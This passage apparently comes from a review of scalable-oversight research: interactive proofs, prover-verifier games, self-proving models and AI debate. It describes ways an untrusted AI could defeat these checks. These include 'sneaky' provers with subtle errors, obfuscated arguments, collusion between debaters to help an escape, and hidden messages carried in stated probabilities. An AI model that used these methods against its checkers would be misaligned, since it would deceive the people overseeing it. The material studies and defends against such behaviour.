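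Suppose a prover claims to have coloured three points red or blue so that no two have the same colour. This is impossible, since two of the three must match. The verifier may ask about only two points. In an ordinary conversation, the prover can always avoid being caught by answering "red" the first time and "blue" the second.

With rewinding, the verifier saves the prover's state after the prover has made its claim. It asks for the colour of one point, restores the saved state, and asks for the colour of another. The restored prover has no trace of the first question, so its second answer can depend only on the saved state and the point asked about. The saved state therefore fixes a colour for all three points. At least one of the three pairs must match, so testing a randomly chosen pair exposes the false claim with probability at least 1/3. After twenty tests, the prover's chance of escaping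 detection is at most (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%.

The full protocol applies this to robust computations. The prover computes all the black-box answers and a record of the whole computation, then encodes them with an error-correcting code. The code makes the encoded versions of different records differ in many places, so a few random readings can reveal a false one. The verifier restores the saved state before each reading. It checks that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output, then compares a random sample of those answers with the black-box function.

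This takes on the order of 1/ε queries, and soundness holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The honest prover's running time grows in proportion to the size of the computation. The verifier has to read the description of the computation once, and after that its time for each new input depends mainly on the input length, the output length and 1/ε.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The black-box function was a small classifier that guessed a digit from six pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. Each computation asked the classifier about many random sets of six pixels from one image and reported whether most of its guesses were a particular digit. The researchers increased the number of guesses from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million), with a chance of error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰:

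| Classifier queries in the computation | Verifier's queries (median) | Verifier's time, relative to running the computation | Prover's time, relative to running the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 2¹⁶ | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 2²² | 76 | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of queries stayed near 76 because ε stayed near 0.31. The chance that 76 random checks miss every false answer is about 0.69⁷⁶, or roughly 2⁻⁴¹. The verifier saved time only when the computation made more than about seven million queries. This comparison understates the protocol's benefit, because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance and each query was just a table lookup. If every query needed a person or a large model, the verifier would start saving time at far fewer queries.

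The test shows how much work the protocol takes, but not that it is useful for this task. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many guesses itself. A prover is useful when the computation processes the answers further, or when later questions depend on earlier answers, and neither was true here. The researchers also selected 50 images for which the computation was robust, so the test doesn't show how common robust tasks are.

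A second experiment compared rewinding with Flock, a fast proof system that uses hash functions, on an ordinary computation with no black-box function. The rewindable prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast, partly because it can use weaker security settings. A Flock prover can retry in private until it finds a false proof that passes, while a rewindable prover gets only one attempt per run and the verifier sees any failure.

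The guarantee fails if the prover has any memory that the verifier does not restore. In the colouring example, the prover could write "first point: red" to an outside file, read the file after the rewind, and answer "blue". A clock could also break the guarantee, because a prover that knows the time could answer the first and second questions differently. The verifier therefore has to control the whole machine and cut it off from everything outside, which is hard with an AI agent that normally uses files and the internet. Saving and restoring a large model also takes time, which the analysis ignores.

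### Signed answers and confidential data

Another way around the impossibility result is to trust whoever answers the questions. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses a black-box function that attaches a digital signature to every answer. The prover cannot forge a signature, so the verifier can rely on a signed answer without repeating the question. The computation does not have to be robust, so the method could cover a contract in which every clause must be acceptable.

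The signer has to keep the signing key secret and sign only genuine answers. If the signer is a person, that person also has to answer every question in the computation. The lawyer would still read all 10,000 clauses, so only the verifier would save work. The method suits databases and automated instruments better than human judgment.

Signatures also help when the data is confidential. For example, an AI concludes from an employee's medical records that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants proof that a doctor's judgment supports this, but should not see the records. A proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim is called zero-knowledge. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no protocol can provide such proofs for every computation that queries a black-box function, even if the verifier may do as much work as the computation. This is because the verifier may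 have to query the function with the confidential data to check an answer. If the function signs its answers, zero-knowledge proofs become possible for all such computations, assuming secure hash functions.

### Safe distillation

All of these protocols check one answer at a time. A related proposal uses interactive proofs to get a whole program from an untrusted AI. The setting is distillation, in which a fast model, *f*, is built to imitate a slower one, *g*. For example, *g* might be a person whose judgment is trustworthy but expensive. The AI supplies *f*, which may contain a deliberate fault. The users have a limited time to examine *f*, consult *g* and question the AI. Then they put *f* to work and can no longer consult *g*.

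The proposal treats this as a game. Each input is a string of *n* bits, and the output is yes or no. Chance picks one critical input, on which a wrong output would be catastrophic. The AI may know which input it is, but the users do not. For each input, the users can either accept the output of *f* or flag it as suspect. They have two goals:

- If *f* is a perfect copy and the AI has been honest throughout, they should flag at most 1% of inputs.
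- If *f* and *g* differ on the critical input, they must flag it.

The theorem is that users limited to polynomial time can achieve this with probability above 98%, for all sufficiently large *n*. It assumes that *g* belongs to a known family of functions, each of which has a description of *n*² bits and runs in polynomial time. The method is as follows:

1. The users ask *g* for its output on *n*³ random inputs and write down the answers.
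2. They consider the set B of all functions in the family that match every recorded answer. The AI states how many functions B contains and gives an interactive proof of that number.
3. For each new input, the AI has to prove that more than 99% of the functions in B give the same output as *f*. If it fails, the users flag the input.

A function that differs from *g* on at least 1/*n* of all inputs would match all *n*³ recorded answers with probability about e^(−n²). The family contains at most 2^(n²) functions, so the chance that any such function gets into B is at most about (2/e)^(n²), which is below one in 10¹³ when *n* is 10. Every function in B is therefore very close to *g*, and on most inputs at least 99% of B gives the right output.

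Suppose B contains 1,000 functions and *f* is wrong on the critical input. At least 990 of the functions will probably be right on that input, so at most 10 will agree with *f* there, but the AI would have to prove that more than 990 do. The proof uses random constraints, much as Christiano's search does. Seven random constraints, each satisfied by half of all functions, would leave about 8 functions out of 990 but probably none out of 10. The AI has to produce a function that satisfies the constraints, matches the recorded answers and agrees with *f* on the critical input. The verifier can check all of this quickly, and repeating the test with new constraints reduces the chance of error.

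The method can use IP = PSPACE, even though *g* is a black-box function, because the users write down the answers from *g* before the proofs begin. After that, every claim the AI has to prove is about a written table and a known family of functions.

The proposal's author lists several weaknesses. The users have to question the AI again for every input they process, so they never become independent of it. The AI has to do extremely hard computations, since B may be a tiny part of a family of 2^(n²) functions. The method is also impractical for the users. As written, the proof keeps the share of flagged inputs below 1% only when *n* is at least 10,000, and *g* then requires *n*³ questions, which is at least a trillion. The AI could also refuse to build *f*, although training might discourage this.

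The assumption that *g* belongs to a simple family may not hold if *g* stands for human judgment. The author suggests that human values as a whole may be very complicated, but that "behave acceptably" may have a fairly short description. Nobody has written such a description down, and the users would need at least a family of functions that is sure to contain it.

The most serious weakness is that the theorem assumes the critical input is chosen at random. Many functions in B may be wrong on a small share of inputs, and a random input is unlikely to be one of them. A hostile system that could choose the input would look for these cases. For example, it could supply a payments program that fails only for one reference number, chosen so that more than 99% of the functions in B make the same mistake. It could then truthfully prove that they agree with its program, and the users would accept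 the wrong output.

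## Training systems to give answers a weaker checker can check

An interactive proof needs a protocol that someone has designed and analysed, and many tasks have no known protocol. For example, when an engineer describes a payments program in ordinary language, there is no polynomial to test at a random point. Researchers have therefore trained two neural networks together, one to argue for answers and a weaker one to check them, hoping that the training would produce a reliable way of checking.

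### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up this training as a game between two networks, a prover and a verifier. The prover sees a yes-or-no question and sends one message. The verifier sees both and gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The verifier's reward rises with the probability it gives to the correct answer, while the prover's reward rises with the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whether or not that is correct. The two networks therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

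The outcome depends on which network commits to a strategy first. A strategy specifies how a network will respond to every possible question, and the second network chooses the best strategy given the first one's. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither network can improve on, given this order.

Suppose the prover moves first, the correct answer is "yes" half the time, and the verifier cannot answer unaided. The prover's penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover commits to messages that reveal the truth, the verifier might learn to give "yes" a probability of 99% when it is correct and 1% when it is not. The penalties are then 0.01 and 4.61, or 2.31 on average. If the prover always sends the same empty message, the verifier's best estimate is 50%, and the penalty is 0.69. The prover does better by hiding the truth, so a sound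 protocol is not an equilibrium.

Now suppose the verifier moves first. The question is whether a number has a factor in a certain range, and the verifier commits to answering "yes" only if the message contains such a factor. The prover's best response is to send a factor whenever one exists, because no other message will get a "yes". A laxer rule would reduce the verifier's reward, because the prover would exploit it. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided the networks can represent one. The verifier must also commit before it sees the question. Otherwise it could adopt the rule "always answer yes" for a question whose answer is "yes", without learning to check anything.

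If both networks commit to their strategies at the same time, a sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a useless arrangement in which the prover sends nonsense and the verifier ignores it. Neither network can fix this by changing its own strategy alone. Anil and colleagues still trained this version, because computing the verifier-first equilibrium takes a lot of computation, and then tested whether the resulting verifier was sound.

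In one task, a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares contained one plus shape, and the verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue. The verifier could see only part of the grid, and the prover's message could direct it to the right place. The trained prover pointed to the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise it pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected the claim.

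A verifier can be accurate in training without being sound, since it may only have learned to recognise some quirk in the prover's false messages. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier, then trained the prover further to persuade it and, separately, used an optimiser to adjust the messages directly. The verifier accepted every true claim in both tests. It rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimised messages. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected no false claims. The paper calls these rejection rates both "precision" and "specificity", but they must be specificity, the share of false claims rejected, because precision cannot be zero when the verifier accepts every true claim.

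### Legibility training on school mathematics

Three years later, researchers at OpenAI applied the game to language models. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, wanted solutions to be legible, meaning that a reader could spot any mistakes in them. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family. The verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. Each round had three steps:

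1. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained a fresh copy of the prover to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

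The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a word problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The correct answer is that the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third, its arithmetic was right, but it had replaced "three times" with "five times" and concluded that the father was 75.

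In the first round, the verifier could have succeeded by recognising style, since even a very small classifier learned to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly. By the last round, the classifier did no better than chance, so the verifier had to rely on something closer to the mathematics.

The researchers then gave 75 people up to 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgments. OpenAI reports that these raters made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer as on less heavily optimised solutions. After the legibility training, people judged solutions about as accurately as the original prover's.

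This also limited the gain in accuracy, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover improved only half as much as it would have if trained for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, against 80% for the prover trained only for correctness.

The incorrect solutions in the main human study were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the study does not show how well people detect deliberate deception. A pilot with ten raters included sneaky solutions, and people became worse at spotting them in later rounds. But the raters saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgments. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. If the effect is real, the training that makes the helpful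 prover easier to check also makes the sneaky prover better at deceiving people.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that separating the job of finding an answer from the job of explaining it might reduce the tax. Kim and Lee tried this by first training a "solver" only to get the right answer, then training a "translator" to rewrite the solver's work for a small verifier without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game.

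The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, including those where the answer was wrong and the verifier had to reject it. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover may have done so badly partly because it could not reason privately before writing its solution. They also did not test the translations with people, so their result shows that the loss of accuracy is avoidable, but not that the translations are easier for people to check.

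### Letting the verifier ask questions

In all these games the prover sends a single message, which limits the verifier to claims with short certificates, as in NP. Hammond and Adam-Day let the two networks exchange several messages. In principle, this lets the verifier check claims in PSPACE, as classical interactive proofs do.

The first task was to decide whether two networks of points and lines are identical apart from the names of the points. The verifier can pick a point in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. With about ten points per network, a verifier that could ask questions learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly. The single-message game brought no improvement, because the verifier could not ask questions.

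Their second test was closer to the engineer's problem. They took Python exercises with human-written solutions and used a language model to insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically changing only seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether each program matched its description. Over eight rounds, the researchers retrained both models on exchanges in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

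Questioning one prover, or two provers that could not communicate, improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of this advantage may come from the training method, which made the lone verifier reject too many programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected for this by sometimes substituting the true verdict during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the protocols changed little.

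They also ran each trained verifier ten times on every test program and counted the programs it misjudged every time. Most of the protocols had significantly fewer of these persistent failures than the lone verifier. This count is more informative for safety than average accuracy. If a verifier judges 9,999 of 10,000 programs correctly and always misjudges the other one, its average error is only 0.01%, but a hostile prover that can choose which program to submit will choose the one the verifier misjudges.

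Hammond and Adam-Day therefore define their game in terms of the verifier's error on its worst input. They prove that a protocol is complete and sound, up to small errors, exactly when it is approximately an equilibrium of this game with the verifier moving first. But the theorem does not show how to reach such an equilibrium. In their experiments, they trained on ordinary examples, which mainly reduces average error. They show that such training can also limit worst-case error if the problem is regular enough, but nobody has shown that checking real software meets that condition.

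### Provers stronger than those in training

A more serious objection is that a stronger prover may fool a verifier that the provers used in training could not. Suppose one in a billion false solutions fools a trained verifier. A prover that tries a million false solutions at random in training has about a one in a thousand chance of finding one that works, so the training will probably never expose the weakness. A more capable prover might search far more solutions or work out the weakness from the verifier's design.

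Anil and colleagues present their tests on frozen verifiers as partial evidence that a protocol can withstand stronger provers. They concede that the verifier might still accept false proofs that are hard to find.

Kirchner and colleagues instead use a narrower definition of soundness, which covers only provers from the same model family as the helpful one. They argue that users need protection only from the kind of model they consult. This definition is reasonable for a company checking a model of known size and training, but it does not help someone questioning a system whose abilities are unknown.

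Kirchner and colleagues also measured how much training an attacker needed. Against verifiers about a hundredth the size of the prover, none of three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. Verifiers a thousandth the size remained vulnerable to two of the three until the fourth round. Legibility training therefore increases the training an attacker needs, but the experiment stopped at 8,000 steps, and a hostile system could train for longer. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no simple way to test a verifier against every prover, even within one family.

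Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their work as a guarantee of safety. They add that the game trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill that might later work on people.

### Self-proving models

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) avoids the objection by training only the prover. The verifier is a fixed program that people wrote and proved sound, so it accepts a wrong answer with at most a small probability *s*, however strong the prover is.

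For example, suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6. It can prove this by supplying the numbers 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger. The verifier only has to check the sum and confirm that 6 divides both numbers. According to Papernotes' summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, one trained model proved its answers to such questions 96% of the time.

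The 96% is an average over questions, while soundness holds for each question separately. If a model convinces the verifier on a fraction β of questions, it must be right on at least a fraction β − *s* of all questions. With β = 0.96 and *s* = 0.01, that is 95%. On unfamiliar questions, the model may prove its answers much less often, but the verifier is no more likely to accept a wrong answer.

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. It can imitate recorded exchanges that the verifier accepted, or generate its own exchanges and learn from the ones the verifier accepts. The second method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so they suggest starting with imitation. They describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a widely used way to train language models, as an implementation of the second method. However, the guarantee applies only when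 the checker is sound, and a set of tests is not a sound checker.

This approach removes the danger of a stronger prover but gives up the original goal. It requires someone to state the task formally and write a sound verifier for it, which the engineer with a plain-language description could not do.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

A proof of soundness normally assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly, which is reasonable for a program but not for a tired engineer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption. A person questions a language model about a fixed claim, and each check has two known limits:

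- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly.

In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong lets the false claim pass. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. They reject the claim as soon as one check fails and accept it once the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers based on earlier questions.

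More checks also give a true claim more chances to be rejected. If an honest model answers each question adequately with probability at least *a*, a true claim survives *n* checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. A review must therefore include enough checks to catch false claims without rejecting too many true ones.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that two tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give a third, C. A person can work out the whole product. Alternatively, the person can pick a random column of 0s and 1s, *r*, and compare A(B*r*) with C*r*, which takes much less arithmetic. A wrong C passes this random check at most half the time. The aim is to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time, with the same total effort for both methods:

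| Method | Chance of doing each check correctly (assumed) | Highest chance of accepting a wrong product | Lowest chance of accepting a right product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the whole product | 93.8% | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 99.1% | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five random checks meet both targets, although each check is weaker than working out the whole product. This result depends on the assumed reliabilities. If working out the whole product were somewhat easier, it would meet both targets too.

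As in the protocol for robust computations, random checks work much less well when only one of many items is faulty. Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule that must meet a list of requirements, such as no speaker being in two places at once. Suppose the schedule violates one of 100 requirements. A random check finds the violation with probability 1/100, so reducing the risk of accepting the schedule to 5% takes 299 random checks, about three times as many as checking the whole list once. If the organiser carries out only 98% of checks correctly, it takes 305, and a faultless schedule is guaranteed only about a 0.2% chance of passing them all.

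An organiser can follow up suspicious answers without losing the guarantee, as long as a fixed share of the checks remains random. But if half are random, the probability of finding the one violation falls from 1/100 to 1/200 per check, unless the follow-up questions happen to find it.

The least certain number is *c*, because it has to hold whatever the model writes. The study's simulations used a second language model as the verifier instead of a person, so they do not measure how reliable human checkers are. The assumption that *c* holds is easiest to defend when the person compares two times in a timetable that the model cannot alter. It is much harder to defend when the person has to follow a long argument, because a hostile model can write the argument so that the person is more likely to make mistakes.

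## Setting two untrusted systems against each other: debate

A person who cannot follow a long argument may still be able to judge one step of it, if someone points to the right step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving this job to a second AI. Two systems compete to convince a human judge:

1. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
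2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of deciding where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to check one fact about passports instead of comparing two destinations in full.

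A debate follows only one of many possible lines of argument, but that line is informative because each system has an incentive to give its strongest reply. Similarly, an amateur can get a good idea of which of two professional Go players is better by watching one game. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

### What ideal debaters could settle

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can shrink a large question. Suppose a system claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are really 168. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to 169. If it says 95 up to 500 and 74 above, its opponent points to the upper half, which contains 73. The system then has to divide its claimed 74 primes between 501–750 and 751–1,000, and so on. After about ten steps, the dispute is about whether one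 particular number is prime, which the judge can check. For all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ of them, the same method takes about 100 steps.

Irving and colleagues call the general result DEBATE = PSPACE. A polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE if both systems play perfectly and the debate takes a polynomial number of steps. A judge who hears from only one system can settle questions in NP, because that system's statement serves as a certificate. Each further turn extends what the judge can settle. Interactive proofs with a single prover also reach PSPACE, but someone must be able to write out the whole computation as a formula. Debate
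 avoids this requirement because it can end with a question for a person.

The judge also needs to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of the debate. For a billion gates, that is about 33 bits.

### Equal opponents and a real contest

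These results assume that both systems have unlimited computing power. In the counting example, the opponent must know how many primes each half contains. The systems must also be about equally able, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues would ensure this by using two copies of the same model.

A debate is also sound only if the opponent of a false claim actually tries to refute it, whereas an interactive proof is sound against every prover. The systems cannot both gain by cooperating within the game, because one's gain is the other's loss, but they might both gain by cooperating outside it. Irving and colleagues consider a system that hacks the debate software so that both systems win forever, and one that manipulates the judge into doing something dangerous. They reply that the other system could win by exposing the attempt, and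 that short statements leave little room for manipulation.

This reply assumes that the other system wants to win. A system that would gain more from an escape than from winning does better to keep quiet about its opponent's attack, and the debate then fails for the same reason as Christiano's search among copies. Zero-sum scoring prevents this only if the systems care mainly about the score. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the first successful attack might free a hostile system before anyone could correct its training.

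Another option is to reward both systems when both are honest, but this would make matters worse. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the systems could earn the reward by telling lies that agree with each other.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics problems in which people played the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop these tricks. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. When the debaters are AI systems, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which does not know how the debate has gone since.

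They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know contain a flaw that neither can find. The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, the product of two large primes. A dishonest system claims that this number is prime. It splits the range in which the smaller factor could lie into two parts and claims that neither part contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so the opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but it cannot tell which without factoring the number. The system can then split either part again. An opponent that guesses at each of twenty splits has about a one in a million chance of ending on a false claim.

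Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust this argument, because factoring is a famously hard problem. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. A dishonest debater can build one without needing to know where the flaw is. The debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way, and so on.

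The judge cannot just side with an opponent who insists there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say this about a true argument. A long argument is easy to doubt even when it is true. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps, and errors in them are independent, the judge must be 99.95% sure of each step to be 95% sure of the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay valid unless it contains many flaws.

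### Writing out every step

One response is to leave nothing for the debaters to search for. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe a debate between a proposer, which defends an answer, and a critic, which attacks it:

1. The proposer writes out every step of its work, including a prediction of each human judgment the work depends on.
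2. The critic points to a step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one human judgment.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, gives the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Someone has to decide whether each study has clear methodological flaws. If there are 500 studies, the proposer predicts how an expert would judge each one, the critic picks out a false prediction, and the expert looks at only that study.

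The number of human judgments stays the same however long the work is, and an honest system needs only slightly more computation than the work takes. The honest system can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol also avoids the impossibility result of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If a prover flips one bit in a table of random bits, an honest critic that knows the table can identify the flipped bit, and the verifier has to look up only that bit.

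Obfuscation fails here because a person could judge every step, so the critic can check each one. But the proposer has to produce the whole argument in steps this small, which may take far longer than finding the answer. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps that no person could judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could. The full argument then has a million steps.

As the post explains, the obfuscation problem returns if the proposer writes only the short version and expands only the step that the critic disputes, for a total of 2,000 steps. The proposer can write 1,000 short steps, one of which is wrong, without either system knowing which. The critic then has to expand them all.

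People's judgments also vary, so a judge may have to ask the same question many times to learn how often people would say "yes". *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the version of the protocol that allows for this. The number of repetitions does not depend on the length of the argument, but it is large. The paper's formula gives about 20 million if an error in the individual judgments changes the final answer by no more than the size of that error. The number needed may be smaller, because proofs often use larger constants than necessary, but nobody could collect 20 million human judgments, so a model trained to predict them would have to supply most of them.

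In this version the proposer states a probability at each step, and the judge accepts small inaccuracies, up to about 1/600. Holland and colleagues show that the proposer can use this tolerance to send a hidden message. For example, it can state probabilities slightly too high to convey one thing and slightly too low to convey another, and still win the debate with a correct answer. The amount of information it can send this way grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest having the critic also look for persistent deviations over many rounds, which reduces the amount of hidden information but does not eliminate it.

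### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short arguments but no longer require the critic to find the flaw:

1. The proposer splits its claim into a few sub-claims.
2. The critic estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. The proposer picks a sub-claim whose estimate it considers wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim.
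4. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining sub-claim.

The proposer gets more reward the further off the critic's estimate is, provided the proposer is right about the direction of the error. Suppose the proposer offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. The proposer will probably pick a true one, so the critic's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the proposer obfuscates again at the next level, the estimate will be off by only about one point, so the proposer gets almost no reward from obfuscation.

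Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a critic with somewhat more computing power than the proposer can always find estimates that the proposer cannot distinguish from the truth. An honest critic therefore wins on average, even if it never finds a flaw.

An honest proposer has a harder task, because the critic can also assign low probabilities to true sub-claims. To win, the proposer needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes only slightly when the probabilities of its sub-claims change slightly. For example, a system defending a payments program must supply enough tests that the program remains credible even if some of them are doubtful. The protocol cannot distinguish true arguments that depend on every detail from obfuscated false ones, so it rejects both, giving up some completeness to remain sound.

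The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The corrected guarantee still has weaknesses. It holds only on average over many questions, and the critic's winning strategy depends on the proposer's, so the proposer has to commit to a strategy first. In the proof, the critic's work grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99.

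### Checking sub-claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it. The proposer says that 66 of them (two thirds) do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so the proposer is lying about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random will find a lie at least a quarter of the time, without knowing where the lies are.

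If the proposer instead says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to change the result, and a random check would find that lie only one time in 50. Li and colleagues let the critic reject such an argument as too sensitive, in which case the proposer loses.

They measure this with a number ρ, which complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If the errors would overturn the conclusion and the critic picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, it finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

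In the example with 66 papers, overturning the conclusion takes 17 errors, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9:

| What the proposer says | Lies needed if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 1 | 2% | 50 |
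| All 99 papers support the claim, and all of them must | 1 | 1% | 99 |

Li and colleagues round the first case to a chance of 1/4 and a ρ of 4. The full protocol repeats the same moves at each level:

1. The proposer splits the claim into *q* sub-claims and answers each one. Under an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, these answers must support its claim.
2. The critic calculates ρ. If it is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses.
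3. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, using the weights, and the debate moves on to that one.
4. After *d* levels, a person judges the last sub-claim.

Suppose that each of the 99 papers rests on 99 findings, and each finding on 99 measurements. With three levels, there are *q*ᵈ = 99³ = 970,299 measurements. If the original claim is false and ρ is 4 at each level, a random path ends at a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, or 1/64. Running the debate 293 times reduces the chance of missing every lie to at most 1%, but requires 293 human judgments. The 2023 protocol would need only one human judgment, but the proposer would have to write out all 970,299 measurements and the critic would have to check them.

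Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both systems, meaning it is the best strategy whatever the other does. If the claim is true and has an argument with a low enough ρ, an honest proposer always wins, because every path ends at a true sub-claim. If the claim is false, the critic only has to calculate the weights and choose at random, without adapting to the proposer, and over enough runs it will almost certainly expose a lie. The guarantee holds for every question. Li and colleagues argue that such a strategy is much easier to reach by training.

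They then prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step, a critic and judge whose chance of error is at most *e* must together consult human judgment at least (1 − 2*e*)ρᵈ times. For ρ = 4, three levels and a 1% chance of error, that is 63 times. The critic's own predictions of what a person would say count towards the total, so the bound also applies to the 2023 protocol.

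The bound assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different and that the protocol treats human judgment as a black-box function. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could avoid the second assumption by, in effect, reading the code that produces human judgments.

The method suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence. Like the protocol for robust computations, it is little help to an engineer looking for a single fault. If all 99 modules must be fault-free, ρ is 99, the same as *q*.

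### Tests with hidden and visible evidence

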